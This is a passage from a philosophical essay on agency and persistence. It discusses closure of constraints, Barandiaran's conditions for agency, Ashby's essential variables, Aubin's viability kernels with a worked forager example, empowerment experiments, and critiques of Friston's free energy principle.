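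This account also explains what the parts of a body are for. Barandiaran and Rama explain that the heart's function is to pump blood because the liver, lungs, veins and other parts depend on that pumping for their own maintenance. They also need the heart to pump at a suitable rate, so it can fail to varying degrees. On the main rival theory, a part's function is whatever made natural selection favour it in the organism's ancestors. The two theories usually agree, but they disagree when a mutation gives an animal a useful new trait. Under closure of constraints, the trait has a function immediately, whereas on the evolutionary theory it has none until selection has favoured it.

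Reproductive organs are harder for the closure theory to explain. A testis may contribute little to keeping its owner alive, yet it has a function. Defenders have responded that the self-maintaining organisation extends over successive generations. This lets the theory explain the function, but it also means that what persists is no longer just the individual animal.

Mossio and his colleagues accept the derived-goals claim. They treat an organism's continued existence as the organism's own purpose, and they explain the functions of its parts by how they contribute to that existence.

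*On the naturalisation of teleology* (2021) challenges attempts to ground purposes in self-organisation, because self-organising processes tend to undermine the conditions they depend on. When we heat a pan of liquid from below, for example, rolling currents form and carry heat upwards faster than conduction would, which helps even out the temperature difference that drives them. The paper favours a theory called teleodynamics, in which several such processes come to depend on one another because each holds back the others' tendency to run down. The objection is strongest against theories that rely on self-organisation alone. Closure of constraints already requires mutual dependence, although it may need to add that the parts also restrain one another. Teleodynamics is a version of the derived-goals claim, since it is meant to explain how systems come to be directed towards their own benefit.

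### Three conditions for agency

An organism can maintain itself without acting, as when it digests a meal in its sleep. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore ask what an agent needs besides self-maintenance. They object that most definitions of agency in robotics and cognitive science rely on words such as "action", "perception" and "goal", which need explaining as much as "agent" does. They start from the plain description of an agent as a system that does something by itself, according to certain goals or norms, in an environment. They draw three conditions from it: individuality, interactional asymmetry and normativity.

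Individuality means that the system marks itself off from its surroundings. A desk, lamp and computer make up a "workplace" only because somebody finds it useful to group them. A cell meets this condition by producing its own membrane and the reactions inside it.

Interactional asymmetry means that the system is a source of its interactions with its environment. One proposal is that the agent must supply the energy. This correctly counts a cell as active when it pumps ions out through its membrane and as passive when water seeps in, but it fails for a gliding bird, which is acting when it flies somewhere even though the wind supplies almost all the energy. Another proposal is to look for statistical evidence that changes in the agent come before changes in the environment. But this has trouble distinguishing someone who dives off a cliff, and is acting, from someone who falls off it, and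 is not, because they move in nearly the same way for nearly all of the descent.

Barandiaran and colleagues' solution is that an agent modulates its interaction with the environment. They write *S* for the state of the system, *E* for the state of the environment and *Q* for the conditions under which the two affect each other:

- d*S*/d*t* = *F*<sub>*Q*</sub>(*S*, *E*)
- d*E*/d*t* = *G*<sub>*Q*</sub>(*S*, *E*)
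- Δ*p* = *H*<sub>*T*</sub>(*S*), where *p* is one of the conditions in *Q*

The first two equations are symmetrical, since each side affects the other. The asymmetry comes from the last equation, in which the system's own state changes one of the conditions during some period *T*. The diver's muscles take her from standing on rock to free fall, and gravity then moves her. The gliding bird tilts a wing, and the same wind carries it in a new direction. Neither has to supply most of the energy or stay in control throughout.

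The bird passes this test, but a dead leaf may pass it too. A leaf curls as it dries, and the curl changes how the wind carries it, so the leaf's state has altered a condition of its interaction with the wind. Barandiaran and colleagues require an agent to do this systematically and repeatedly, which probably excludes the leaf. A better reason to exclude it is that the curl serves no need of the leaf's, but that reason depends on the normativity condition rather than on asymmetry. Barandiaran and colleagues accept that asymmetry doesn't capture how an action aims at an outcome, and that their account of modulation is incomplete.

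Normativity requires the interaction to be subject to a norm that the system generates. Their full definition is meant to show how one kind of organisation produces all three features. First, an agent is a network of processes. Each process depends on at least one other, enables at least one other, and would run down if isolated. The network also relies on conditions in its environment. Second, the agent changes how it interacts with that environment in ways that help to maintain some of its processes. A living thing that has to regulate its interaction with its surroundings meets this definition automatically. Something that isn't alive could also meet it, because the processes needn't be chemical.

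The detailed definition doesn't mention goals, so a defender of the no-goals claim could adopt it, although Barandiaran and colleagues hold the derived-goals claim.

### The regress argument

Barandiaran and colleagues' argument that some things must mark themselves off has six steps:

1. An agent is an individual, distinct from its surroundings.
2. Either an individual marks itself off or an observer marks it off.
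3. An observer is an agent, and so an individual.
4. If every individual needed an observer to mark it off, every observer would need another observer, without end.
5. An endless series of observers would not explain how any of them came to be an individual.
6. So at least one individual marks itself off.

Step 2 leaves out the possibility that physical cohesion alone can make something an individual. A pebble has a surface where the strong bonds between its molecules end and the air begins. Nobody had to draw that boundary, and the pebble does nothing to maintain it. If cohesion is enough, the series of observers could end with something that doesn't produce itself. Barandiaran and colleagues reply to a similar suggestion that it remains unclear what belongs to a planetary system until an observer decides. That seems right about planetary systems, which have no definite edge, but less convincing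 about pebbles.

Step 4 also assumes that the observers form a line, but they might form a circle, as when the members of a community recognise one another as persons. Barandiaran and colleagues can't object that circles in general explain nothing, because on their own theory the processes in a cell sustain one another in this way. To reject the circle of observers, they would need the further premise that mutual recognition, unlike mutual production, can't bring individuals into being. This premise is plausible, since people must exist before they can recognise anyone.

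Even if we accept every step, the argument shows only that some individuals mark themselves off, while the definition requires every agent to do so. Suppose engineers decide what counts as part of a robot, and the engineers, being alive, mark themselves off. The series ends after one step without a regress, so the argument can't show that the robot isn't an agent. To exclude it, Barandiaran and colleagues need their separate claim that a borrowed identity isn't enough for agency, and the regress argument doesn't support that claim.

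### Habits and sensorimotor identity

Much of what animals do has little direct connection with metabolism, so a theory based only on cell survival would struggle to explain why someone insists on drinking from a particular glass. Barandiaran and Rama extend the theory to behaviour by arguing that habits maintain themselves too. They compare a habit to a riverbed, which channels the water that carves it deeper. Repeating a habit strengthens the nerves and muscles that make it possible.

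Barandiaran and Rama think that a single habit is more like a parasite than a subject. But habits come to depend on one another, and a large enough network of them forms a sensorimotor identity, a way of behaving that has its own conditions for continuing. An action can then go well or badly depending on whether it supports this network, much as a reaction in a cell can support or threaten the cell's metabolism.

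Goals enter the theory as temporary constraints that shape how behaviour unfolds. An obvious way to define them would be as attractors, the states towards which a system tends to move. But then whatever state an agent ended up in would have been its goal, so it could never fail, and the ultimate goal of every living thing would be to die. Barandiaran and Rama avoid this by looking at the whole course of an action:

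- **Beginning.** The goal must shape the behaviour from the start. If I find a 50-euro note while out walking, the walk wasn't directed towards the note, although bending down to pick it up is.
- **Corrections.** The agent must be able to compensate for disturbances, such as a gust of wind, and to try another way if it meets an obstacle, such as a closed road.
- **End.** Success or failure must make a difference to what the agent does next. A faulty washing machine that repeats its programme for ever isn't persisting in a goal.

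They apply these requirements to the A-not-B error, which the psychologist Jean Piaget described. An experimenter hides a toy at place A, and an infant of 8 to 12 months finds it. After at least three such trials, the experimenter hides the toy at place B while the infant watches. A few seconds later, the infant searches at A. The error gets more common with more A trials and, up to a point, with a longer delay. It usually disappears around 12 months.

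Several results suggest that habits of movement are at least part of the reason infants search at A, and that a belief that the toy is still there would not fully explain the error. Infants do better on the B trials if they stand instead of sitting, and they don't make the error reliably if they only have to look towards the toy. In one experiment, infants had gone to their left to reach A. The experimenter then moved them to the other side of the table, where B was on their left, and they went to the correct place because they kept going left.

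Barandiaran and Rama attribute the error to the infant failing to coordinate two conflicting tendencies. The memory of earlier movements draws the infant towards A, while a short-term memory of the hidden toy draws it towards B. The search is still goal-directed. If the experimenter shifts the box at A, the infant changes course, and after searching in the wrong place it looks more at the people nearby, as if it had expected to find something. Infants repeat the error for about five to seven trials and then correct it. Barandiaran and Rama found little published evidence about what infants do immediately after a mistake, and none about how they deal with obstacles during this task, so parts of their case rest on other experiments and on what psychologists have told them.

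These findings support the idea that an act can be both goal-directed and mistaken, but they give less support to the idea that its goal comes from self-maintenance. An infant that misses the toy does not appear to be in danger of losing its sensorimotor identity. A defender of a goal-directed account can also say of the same experiment that the infant wants the toy and an old habit interferes.

Barandiaran and Rama make the derived-goals claim especially explicit. They arrange goals in levels, with the maintenance of the whole sensorimotor organisation at the top and each lower goal as a means to one above it. They also recognise norms that don't direct an agent towards anything, such as "do not fall down" and "do not cross this line". They suggest treating these as states that repel behaviour instead of attracting it, but leave the details for later work. If staying alive were a norm of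 this kind, the top of their hierarchy would be a limit to stay within rather than an end to reach.

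## Viability theory: staying within limits instead of maximising

Viability theory is a branch of mathematics about systems that must stay within limits, and it doesn't assume that they maximise anything. It could therefore give a persistence account of agency the kind of exact definitions that decision theory gives a goal-directed account. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby had described survival in similar terms decades earlier.

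### Essential variables

In *Design for a Brain*, Ashby (1952) wanted to show that a nervous system could be a machine and still produce adaptive behaviour. He needed a definition of survival that an observer could apply without guessing at an animal's purposes, so he began with "essential variables". These variables matter to survival and are so closely linked that a large change in one soon leads to large changes in the others. If a rat's pulse drops to zero, its breathing soon stops and its body cools to room temperature. A drop in a man's blood pressure from 120 millimetres of mercury to 30 will quickly kill him, whereas cutting his hair from four inches to one is harmless.

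An observer can find the essential variables of a species by starting its members in many different states and watching what happens. An animal soon recovers from a large change in some variables, but a large change in an essential variable makes it drift further and further from its original condition until it has become something very different. Ashby didn't think the line between essential variables and the others had to be sharp.

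Ashby's definition says that an animal survives as long as its essential variables stay within their limits, and that behaviour is adaptive if it keeps them there. For example, a person's blood glucose should stay between about 0.06% and 0.18%. If it falls below about 0.07%, the adrenal glands secrete adrenaline, which makes the liver release glucose. If it rises above 0.18%, the kidneys excrete some of it. The definition also covers learned behaviour. A kitten may walk almost into the first fire it meets, but an experienced cat sits at a distance that keeps its skin neither too hot nor too cold. Ashby also applied the definition to cars, whose springs limit the stress on the passengers' bones.

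Ashby concluded that adaptive behaviour is the behaviour of a stable system. By "stable" he meant that the system never leaves a certain region, which is less demanding than Nagel's requirement that it return to a particular state or path. An animal whose temperature varied within its limits and never settled would still be stable in Ashby's sense. But he didn't hold the no-goals claim. He called keeping the variables within limits the "end" of each bodily mechanism, and he described automatic machines as goal-seeking.

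In a lecture on Ashby's ideas, Di Paolo (2006) said that an organism faces disintegration or loss of identity when its essential variables leave their limits. On this reading, the limits mark where the organism would stop being what it is, so Ashby's theory is a persistence account.

An animal can be well within all its limits and already be doomed. An antelope that is two days' walk from the nearest water, and can survive only one more day without drinking, may still have normal temperature and blood pressure. Ashby defined survival for a whole course of behaviour, so he could say that the antelope won't survive, but he didn't give a general method for working out which states still have a safe course ahead of them.

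### Working out which states are doomed

The French mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin developed viability theory to answer questions of this kind. Aubin (1993), in *Anti-Pollution Tax Policy*, describes systems that must obey constraints at every instant "under 'death penalty'". The theory uses three main ideas:

- The safe set, *K*, contains the states in which the system still exists or still meets its constraints.
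- The viability kernel, Viab(*K*), contains the states in *K* from which at least one course of action stays in *K* for ever.
- The permitted actions in a state *x* of the kernel are those that keep the system in the kernel: *R*(*x*) = {*a* : the next state after *a* is in Viab(*K*)}.

Aubin uses the term "regulation map" for the rule that gives the permitted actions for each state. Continuous time has no "next state", so *Smooth and Heavy Viable Solutions* (Aubin, 1991) uses directions of movement instead. For a set *K* in which the system can remain, the regulation map is *R*<sub>*K*</sub>(*x*) = {*u* ∈ *U*(*x*) : *f*(*x*, *u*) ∈ *T*<sub>*K*</sub>(*x*)}, where *U*(*x*) contains the available controls, *f*(*x*, *u*) is the velocity that control *u* produces, and *T*<sub>*K*</sub>(*x*) contains the velocities that do not point out of *K*.

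A hypothetical forager has between 0 and 4 units of energy and dies at 0. It is either at its nest or in a field. At the nest it can stay or walk to the field, and each costs 1 unit. In the field it can eat, which adds 2 units up to the maximum of 4, or walk back, which costs 1. The eight states in which the forager is alive make up the safe set.

We can find the viability kernel by deleting every state from which all actions lead out of the set, then repeating this on the smaller set until there are no more states to delete. *Viability Kernel for Ecosystem Management Models* (2009) confirms that this procedure yields the kernel in discrete time.

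On the first pass, we remove only "nest, energy 1", because the forager will die whether it stays or walks. On the second pass, we check whether any other state leads only to that one. Two states have an action that leads there, but each also has an alternative, so we remove nothing else and the kernel contains seven states.

| State | If it stays or eats | If it walks | Permitted actions |
|---|---|---|---|
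| Nest, 1 | dead | dead | none |
| Nest, 2 | nest, 1 | field, 1 | walk |
| Nest, 3 | nest, 2 | field, 2 | stay or walk |
| Nest, 4 | nest, 3 | field, 3 | stay or walk |
| Field, 1 | field, 3 | dead | eat |
| Field, 2 | field, 4 | nest, 1 | eat |
| Field, 3 | field, 4 | nest, 2 | eat or walk |
| Field, 4 | field, 4 | nest, 3 | eat or walk |

If the forager walks home from "field, energy 2", it arrives alive with 1 unit of energy, but both of its next options kill it. A rule that forbade only immediately fatal actions would allow the walk. The walk is not among the permitted actions, even though these are defined without specifying how much energy is best.

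If walking used 2 units of energy instead of 1, the deletions would spread. The first pass would still delete "nest, energy 1". The second would delete "nest, energy 2", because staying leads to the state just deleted and walking uses up all the forager's energy. If the field had no food and every action used 1 unit, all eight states would be deleted within four passes. *The method of characteristics revisited. A viability approach* gives a general result of this kind for continuous time. Under suitable conditions, if the kernel of a bounded safe set is empty, there is a longest time the system can stay in the set, wherever it starts.

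Once a system is outside its kernel, no action within the model can save it. *Collective management of environmental commons with multiple usages* (2021) describes two remaining options, which are to study the system's resilience or redefine the problem. Rain might save the antelope, for instance, but that would mean the original model of its situation was wrong.

### Dying animals and idle rocks

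The requirement to stay in the safe set forever makes the theory hard to apply to organisms. Every animal dies eventually, so a realistic model of an animal over unlimited time has an empty kernel. We could instead require survival over a fixed period. In the field without food, for example, the forager needs at least 3 units of energy to survive two more steps. This is still a constraint, but somebody has to choose the period.

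Another option is to look for the courses of action that keep the system in its safe set for as long as possible. *A viability approach to the coupling of climate and economic systems* (2010) calls these "persistent evolutions". This avoids choosing a period, but it ranks options by how long the system lasts, so a theorist who defines agency this way has replaced the limit with an objective.

The viability kernel also doesn't distinguish systems that must act to survive from those that needn't. Even a rock has a non-empty kernel on any ordinary timescale. In *Viability and Capturability*, Aubin (2011) defines a stricter set, the invariance kernel, which contains the states from which every possible course stays in the safe set. The rock has only one possible course, so its two kernels are the same. The forager's invariance kernel is empty, because from any state it can die by going to the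 nest and staying there.

This difference gives us a rough mathematical counterpart to precariousness. A system with a large viability kernel and a small invariance kernel can last, but whether it lasts depends on how it acts. The match isn't exact, since a robot near the edge of a cliff has the same pattern of kernels, but its parts wouldn't decay if it stopped moving.

### Several ways to stay alive

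The forager has only one permitted action in three of its seven kernel states, and two in the other four. There are 2<sup>7</sup> = 128 plans that assign a fixed action to each kernel state, and 2<sup>4</sup> = 16 of them keep the forager alive from every kernel state. Under one of these 16, it eats in the field for ever. Under another, it goes home whenever it has at least 3 units of energy.

The number of permitted actions can differ between systems that have the same kernel. In *Beyond Basins of Attraction*, Heim and Spröwitz (2018) compared two simplified models of running, one with an ordinary spring for a leg and one with a jointed leg that behaves like a nonlinear spring. The state was the height of the body at the top of each bound, and the action was the angle at which the leg would land. A run failed if the body hit the ground or started to move backwards. They calculated the result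 of each combination on a grid of 800 heights by 800 angles, then used repeated deletion to find the combinations from which the runner could continue for ever.

The two legs could keep running from the same heights, but the jointed leg could land at many more angles and so tolerate a less accurate controller. Heim and Spröwitz could establish this before choosing a goal for the controller, such as running fast or saving energy. They also found that in these models almost every action that avoided immediate failure was viable. Traps like the forager's walk home occurred only in unusual cases, so how much the kernel adds to a simple rule against immediate failure depends on the system.

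A permitted set with several members doesn't determine what the system will do. Aubin acknowledges that viability constraints may not be "discriminating enough", and proposes an inertia principle, under which the controls stay constant as long as viability is not at stake. Trajectories that follow this principle are called "heavy". *Heavy Viable Trajectories* gives the formal version, in which the controls change as slowly as possible at each instant while keeping the system viable.

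Suppose the forager starts at the nest with 4 units and follows the principle by staying put until it must move. After two steps it is down to 2 units and has to walk. It reaches the field with 1 unit, eats, and stays there eating forever. It survives, but it does nothing to avoid death until it is a single bad step away.

Aubin gives the example of a tax on a polluting product. Production must be high enough to meet people's basic needs and low enough to keep pollution tolerable. Suppose production must stay between 10 and 20 units, grows by 2 units a year with no tax, and grows by 1 unit a year less for each unit of tax. If the tax can change instantly, it can stay at zero until production reaches 20 and then jump to 2, which stops the growth.

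Now suppose that the tax can rise by at most 1 unit a year. Stopping growth then takes two years, during which production rises by another 2 units, so the tax has to start rising by the time production reaches 18. At 19 with no tax, production is still within its limits, but it will exceed them even if the tax starts rising at full speed. The kernel therefore has to be defined over both production and the tax. On a heavy course, the tax stays at zero until production reaches 18 and then rises at full speed, and production stops growing at exactly 20.

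The inertia principle thus leaves the system at the highest level of pollution anyone will tolerate. Aubin notes that a system is more robust the further it is from the boundary, so this is a poor place to stop if the model might be slightly wrong. But he offers the principle as a description of systems that nobody steers, and doesn't claim it is good policy.

Aubin also contrasts the principle with what he calls "the teleological trend assigning aims to be achieved". He argues that, unlike optimal control theory, viability theory needs no single decision-maker, no criterion to optimise over time and no knowledge of the future. In *Ockham's razor*, he derives cyclic behaviour from viability and inertia constraints alone, rather than from equations with cycles built in, so a system that seems to follow a schedule may not have one.

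His claim about the future needs qualifying. The forager can follow the table above without predicting anything, because it only has to look up its present state. But we had to know what every action would do in every state to draw up the table, and the case against walking home depends on what happens a step later. The later consequences were therefore taken into account when the rule was produced. For a real animal, natural selection could produce such a rule, since lineages that walked home too early would tend to die out.

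Viability theory still includes some optimising. A heavy course minimises the rate at which the controls change, so choosing one means ranking options by how much they disturb the controls rather than by their results. Aubin also allows a system to improve its state according to a preference while it remains viable. The theory shows, however, that the safe set, the kernel and the permitted actions can all be defined without a preference among the states in the safe set. A critic can still call the limit a coarse goal, as with the foraging robot.

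### Adding control to persistence

Viability theory isn't a theory of agency. Aubin applies it to markets, species and cultures, and often assumes that nobody in particular governs the controls. In the preprint *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026), Ioannis Tsiokos tries to define an agent by persistence and a second requirement, that it can make a difference to its surroundings, as someone does by throwing a stone. Tsiokos calls the existence of a persisting system with an interface for action "agenthood", and its ability to make a difference "agency".

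He measures persistence with the viability kernel and difference-making with empowerment, a quantity that Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced in 2005. The idea is to treat an agent's actions as messages sent into its surroundings. Empowerment is the largest amount of information, in bits, that an observer could get about which actions the agent took by looking at the result:

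Emp = max<sub>*p*(*α*)</sub> *I*(*A*; *Y*)

Here *α* is a sequence of actions, *p*(*α*) is the probability of choosing it, *A* is the sequence chosen and *Y* is the later state of the part of the world we are observing. *I*(*A*; *Y*) is the mutual information between *A* and *Y*, or how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. We take the maximum over all possible distributions *p*, so the measure depends on what the agent could do rather than what it tends to do.

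When the result of each action is certain, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different results the agent can bring about. At the nest with 4 units of energy, the forager can bring about two results in one step, so its empowerment is 1 bit. Over two steps it has four sequences of actions but only three results, because staying twice and walking out and back both leave it at the nest with 2 units. Its empowerment is then log<sub>2</sub> 3, or about 1.58 bits. If we observe only its location, there are two results and its empowerment falls to 1 bit. Noise also lowers empowerment. If each one-step command had an 11% chance of producing the opposite result, the forager would have about 0.5 bits instead of 1.

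Tsiokos tests his definition in a small simulated world. A system moves left or right around a ring, suffers damage at random, and has a budget for its actions, including repair. A two-step internal clock can change the effect of a move. He allows only sequences of actions that use no more than the starting budget in total.

Tsiokos's kernel is stricter than the basic version because it accounts for chance. An action counts as safe only if every outcome with a probability above zero stays inside the kernel. If the forager's attempts to eat had even a 1% chance of failing and making it lose 1 unit, its kernel would be empty, since an unbroken run of failures is always possible. Tsiokos accepts that the rule is conservative and that other applications may need one that tolerates some risk.

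### Results from the ring-world

In a preliminary check, Tsiokos found that a system with only one available action has 0 bits of empowerment over one, two or three steps, however much it moves. This follows from the definition, but it helps a persistence account by excluding the rock. He also tried a system whose next state depends on an external schedule. A modeller who mistakes the schedule for the system's own choice calculates 1 bit of empowerment instead of the correct 0. So we can use the measure to determine whether an action makes a difference only after we have correctly decided what counts as an action.

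Another experiment tests whether the system remains recognisable as an object when an observer can't see the damage. The observer's label for the system includes its position, budget and clock setting. For each label, Tsiokos averages over the hidden damage, runs the world for some number of steps, and records the most likely label at the end. This gives a map *E* from labels to labels. The "packaging defect" is the proportion of labels for which applying *E* twice gives a different result from applying it once. If the defect is 0, *E* takes every label to one that it leaves unchanged.

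Over two steps, the defect was 1 when the system always moved right and couldn't repair itself, and 0 when it repaired any damage before moving. Tsiokos concludes that being an object at this level of description requires maintenance.

I don't think the experiment shows quite that. The label includes position, so an undamaged system that reliably moved two places to the right every two steps would also have a defect of 1, since applying the map twice would move it four places. A system that stops for repairs moves less. Some of the fall may therefore come from standing still. A further comparison of several versions of the ring-world, all over two steps, gives another reason for doubt:

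| Version | States in the kernel | Median empowerment (bits) | Packaging defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 64 | 1.661 | 0.333 |
| Clock does not affect moves | 64 | 1.122 | 0.333 |
| Imperfect repair | 64 | 1.557 | 0 |
| No repair | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Here the defect appears in the full model but not in the version without repair. Repair therefore doesn't reduce the defect in every setting, and the fall from 1 to 0 is specific to one comparison. Removing repair empties the viability kernel, which is better evidence that maintenance matters.

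The table also shows that control can increase without any change in persistence. When the clock affects moves, going left and then right can have a different result from going right and then left, which gives the system more distinguishable futures. Its empowerment over two steps rises by about half, while the size of its kernel stays the same. Over one step, the clock doesn't change empowerment, because there is no order of moves to matter.

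In the last main experiment, Tsiokos tested the system at three skill levels, with fewer slips at each higher level, and made all actions free. Median two-step empowerment rose from 0.73 bits to 1.00 and then to 1.34. Slips add noise to the channel from actions to results, so we would expect them to lower empowerment. The experiment mainly measures by how much.

Tsiokos also varied the rate of damage and the cost of repair, and found that empowerment collapsed wherever the kernel did. He takes this as evidence that agency requires maintenance under noise. But he sets empowerment to 0 by convention whenever the kernel is empty, so the two were bound to collapse together. The result doesn't show that a system about to perish has no influence on the world, and the honeybee has a great deal of influence when it delivers its fatal sting.

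Empowerment also counts actions that would destroy the agent. At the nest with 2 units, the forager can stay or walk, so it has 1 bit of empowerment, but only walking is permitted. If we counted only permitted actions, its empowerment would be 0 there and in the two other states with only one permitted action. Tsiokos's budget rule excludes actions that exceed the system's budget, which isn't the same as excluding those that lead out of the kernel.

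Tsiokos says that his results don't support stronger claims about goals, consciousness or real organisms, and don't show that empowerment is the final measure of agency. An agent with high empowerment may be "aimless", and a strongly goal-directed system may have little empowerment. He assumes the boundary between the system and its surroundings, and he doesn't model norms. He says only that he did not claim an agent must have goals, which is weaker than the no-goals claim. His model provides a definition of agency that doesn't mention goals, but we still need a reason to think that whatever meets it is an agent.

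One reason for doubt is that Tsiokos chooses his limits, whereas an observer can find Ashby's by seeing which changes kill an animal. In most of Tsiokos's experiments, a state is safe if the system has at least 1 unit left in its budget. When he varies the noise, he also requires the system to be undamaged, so a damaged system with a full budget is safe in one experiment and unsafe in another. The mathematics works equally well with either limit. It would also work for a thermostat that has to keep a room between 19 and 21 degrees, even though the thermostat would survive at 15.

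## Physical theories of persistence: free energy, entropy and information

Viability theory needs somebody to specify which states are safe. The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle uses statistics instead, defining the states a system must stay in as those in which we usually find it. Nave (2022), in *Every body's gotta eat*, quotes Friston as hoping to unify all adaptive and self-organising behaviour under a single imperative: "avoid surprises and you will last longer".

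### Lasting as the avoidance of surprise

The surprisal of a state *x* is −ln *p*(*x*), where *p*(*x*) is the long-run probability of finding the system in that state. Rare states have high surprisal, even if the system feels no surprise. Suppose a mammal's temperature follows a bell curve around 37 degrees with a standard deviation of 0.5. Its surprisal is 2 units higher at 38 degrees than at 37. At 39 degrees it is 8 units higher than at 37, because that temperature is about 3,000 times rarer.

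The argument from lasting to minimising has four steps:

1. A system that lasts keeps returning to its characteristic states, so its long-run probabilities settle down and stop changing.
2. Random disturbances push the system towards other states. Since the probabilities don't spread out, the system's average motion must counteract the disturbances.
3. We can write this average motion in terms of surprisal. In the simplest case, *f*(*x*) = (*Q* − Γ)∇ℑ(*x*), where ℑ(*x*) = −ln *p*(*x*). Γ reflects the strength of the disturbances, and its term moves the system towards lower surprisal. The *Q* term moves it round among equally probable states.
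4. The system therefore moves, on average, as if it were trying to minimise its surprisal.

The "as if" enters at step 4, because step 3 only rewrites the motion. If the mammal's temperature returns to 37 at a rate of *k* per degree of deviation, then *f*(*x*) = −*k*(*x* − 37). The slope of its surprisal is 4(*x* − 37) and Γ is *k*/4, so −Γ∇ℑ is also −*k*(*x* − 37). The second formula adds no force, and nothing in the animal has to calculate a probability. The system's average surprisal also stays constant over time, because the disturbances raise it as fast as the average motion lowers it.

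Unlike a safe set, surprisal grades every state, so 37 degrees counts as better than 37.4 even if both are safe. The principle therefore has a goal in Nagel's sense, a state to which the system returns, and it also has the form of a ranking. But the ranking comes from where the system spends its time, and we would need a further argument to show that the system prefers to be there.

### Blankets and beliefs

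Friston also wants to explain how a system can seem to know about its surroundings. He divides the world into external states *η*, internal states *μ* and, between them, a Markov blanket *b*, a term from Judea Pearl's work on probabilistic models. The blanket consists of sensory states *s*, through which the outside affects the inside, and active states *a*, through which the inside affects the outside. For a bacterium, these might be the states of its receptors and of the filaments that it swims with. The defining condition is that once we know the blanket's state, the inside tells us nothing more about the outside:

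*p*(*η*, *μ* | *b*) = *p*(*η* | *b*) *p*(*μ* | *b*)

Each state of the blanket still goes with a typical inside and a typical outside. When a bacterium's receptors have caught a lot of sugar, for example, its chemistry tends to be in a certain condition and the water tends to be rich in sugar. An observer can therefore treat the cell's chemistry as standing for a probability distribution *q*(*η*) over conditions outside, as though the cell had a belief about the water. The free energy is then

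*F* = −ln *p*(*s*, *a*, *μ*) + *D*[*q*(*η*) ‖ *p*(*η* | *s*, *a*, *μ*)]

The first term is the surprisal of the system and its blanket. The second measures how far the "belief" is from the correct distribution. This second term is never negative, so free energy is always at least as large as surprisal, and equals it when the belief is exactly right. A system that reduces its free energy acts as if it were both improving its beliefs and changing the world to fit them.

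This second "as if" is more demanding than the first, because a system can tend to return to its usual states without representing anything internally.

Goals reappear more explicitly when theorists use the free energy principle to model planning, an approach known as active inference. According to Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, an active inference agent tries to bring its future states close to a target distribution, which the modeller has to specify. They prove that when the world is deterministic and the agent plans over an unlimited but discounted future, it is equivalent to an ordinary reward maximiser that gets 1 for every moment alive and 0 once dead. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026), in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, tried to give such an agent as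 few preferences as possible. They made every state equally desirable except having no energy, an exception they still had to specify by hand.

### Objections to the mathematics

*A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (Biehl, Pollock and Kanai, 2021) gave counterexamples to a central step in Friston's original argument, where he rewrites the motion of a system with a Markov blanket in terms of free energy. It also showed that different papers use non-equivalent definitions of the blanket. It did not conclude that the general idea was worthless. Friston, Da Costa and Parr replied that the criticism concerned an early formulation, and restated the argument with more explicit assumptions about how the groups of states can affect one another.

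Those assumptions matter because a physical barrier can fail to be a Markov blanket. Suppose outdoor air warms or cools a wall, which warms or cools a room, with no influence in the other direction. The wall is at the same temperature on two evenings, but the room is warmer on the first. The wall has probably been cooling on that first evening, so the outdoor air is probably colder than on the second. The room's temperature therefore provides information about the outdoor air that the wall's present temperature does not, even though the air affects the room only through the wall.

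Aguilera, Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2022), in *How Particular Is the Physics of the Free Energy Principle?*, looked for suitable Markov blankets in weakly interacting linear systems, which are among the simplest possible, and found that the principle's conditions held only for a narrow range of parameters. To meet these conditions, a system needs a symmetry between perception and action that would be very unusual in a living thing. The principle's derivation also equates the motion of a system's average state with the average of the system's motions. These generally differ, because what a system does next depends on its history as well as its present blanket.

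In reply, Conor Heins and Lancelot Da Costa worked out when limited interaction between inside and outside produces a blanket, for systems whose long-run probabilities follow a bell curve. Friston and his colleagues have also reformulated the principle in terms of paths through time, which makes it less dependent on a steady state. These replies clarify which systems the principle applies to, but they also weaken the claim that everything that persists must obey it in its full, belief-like form.

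Bruineberg, Dołęga, Dewhurst and Baltieri (2022), in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, object that even a genuine blanket may be only a feature of a model. In a model where the season affects whether it rains, and rain affects whether the grass is wet, rain is a Markov blanket between the season and the grass, but nobody thinks it is the boundary of an object. If we add to the model a sprinkler that people use more in summer, rain no longer separates the other two variables, even though the weather is the same. Bruineberg and colleagues accept blankets as tools for reasoning about models, but argue that treating them as the real boundaries of organisms requires extra philosophical assumptions.

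Maxwell Ramstead, Dalton Sakthivadivel and Friston answered that the free energy principle is a way of modelling things that look as if they model their surroundings, and that using it doesn't require confusing the model with the thing. This is a reasonable defence of the principle as a scientific method. It is less helpful to a persistence account of agency, which requires the bacterium to have a boundary of its own, not just to appear bounded in a useful model.

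### Pendulums, power grids and cells

*Laying Down a Forking Path* (Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer, 2022) argues that self-production and free energy are in tension, although both concern systems that keep themselves going. A steady state has probabilities that don't change with time, whereas an organism's development changes what it can do and even which variables we need to describe it. A tadpole, for example, has different characteristic states from the frog it becomes. The paper also denies that having a statistical boundary amounts to a system marking itself off, as a cell does by making a membrane.

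Nave's main objection is that the free energy principle reduces an organism's autonomy to a kind of stability that a pendulum also has. A pendulum returns to its resting position after a push, and a mammal returns to a body temperature of 37 degrees. We can describe both equally well as minimising surprisal. She argues that free energy theorists must either treat talk of purposes as merely convenient or attribute purposes to nearly everything.

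Her more challenging comparison is with the control centre of Britain's electricity grid, which keeps the voltage at 400 kilovolts by adjusting prices and calling on reserve power stations. It forecasts demand and acts in advance, and it depends on its own success because it runs on electricity. But it needs this activity only to keep operating, not to exist. If the power fails for a week, its transistors and copper wires will still be there, and it can carry on as before when the power returns. A bacterium deprived of energy for long enough falls apart, and restoring the supply won't rebuild it.

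Nave does not think the usual enactive definition captures this difference either. She prefers closure of constraints, in which the parts of an organism maintain one another. She concludes that only such systems have their own existence as the goal of their operations. This is a version of the derived-goals claim.

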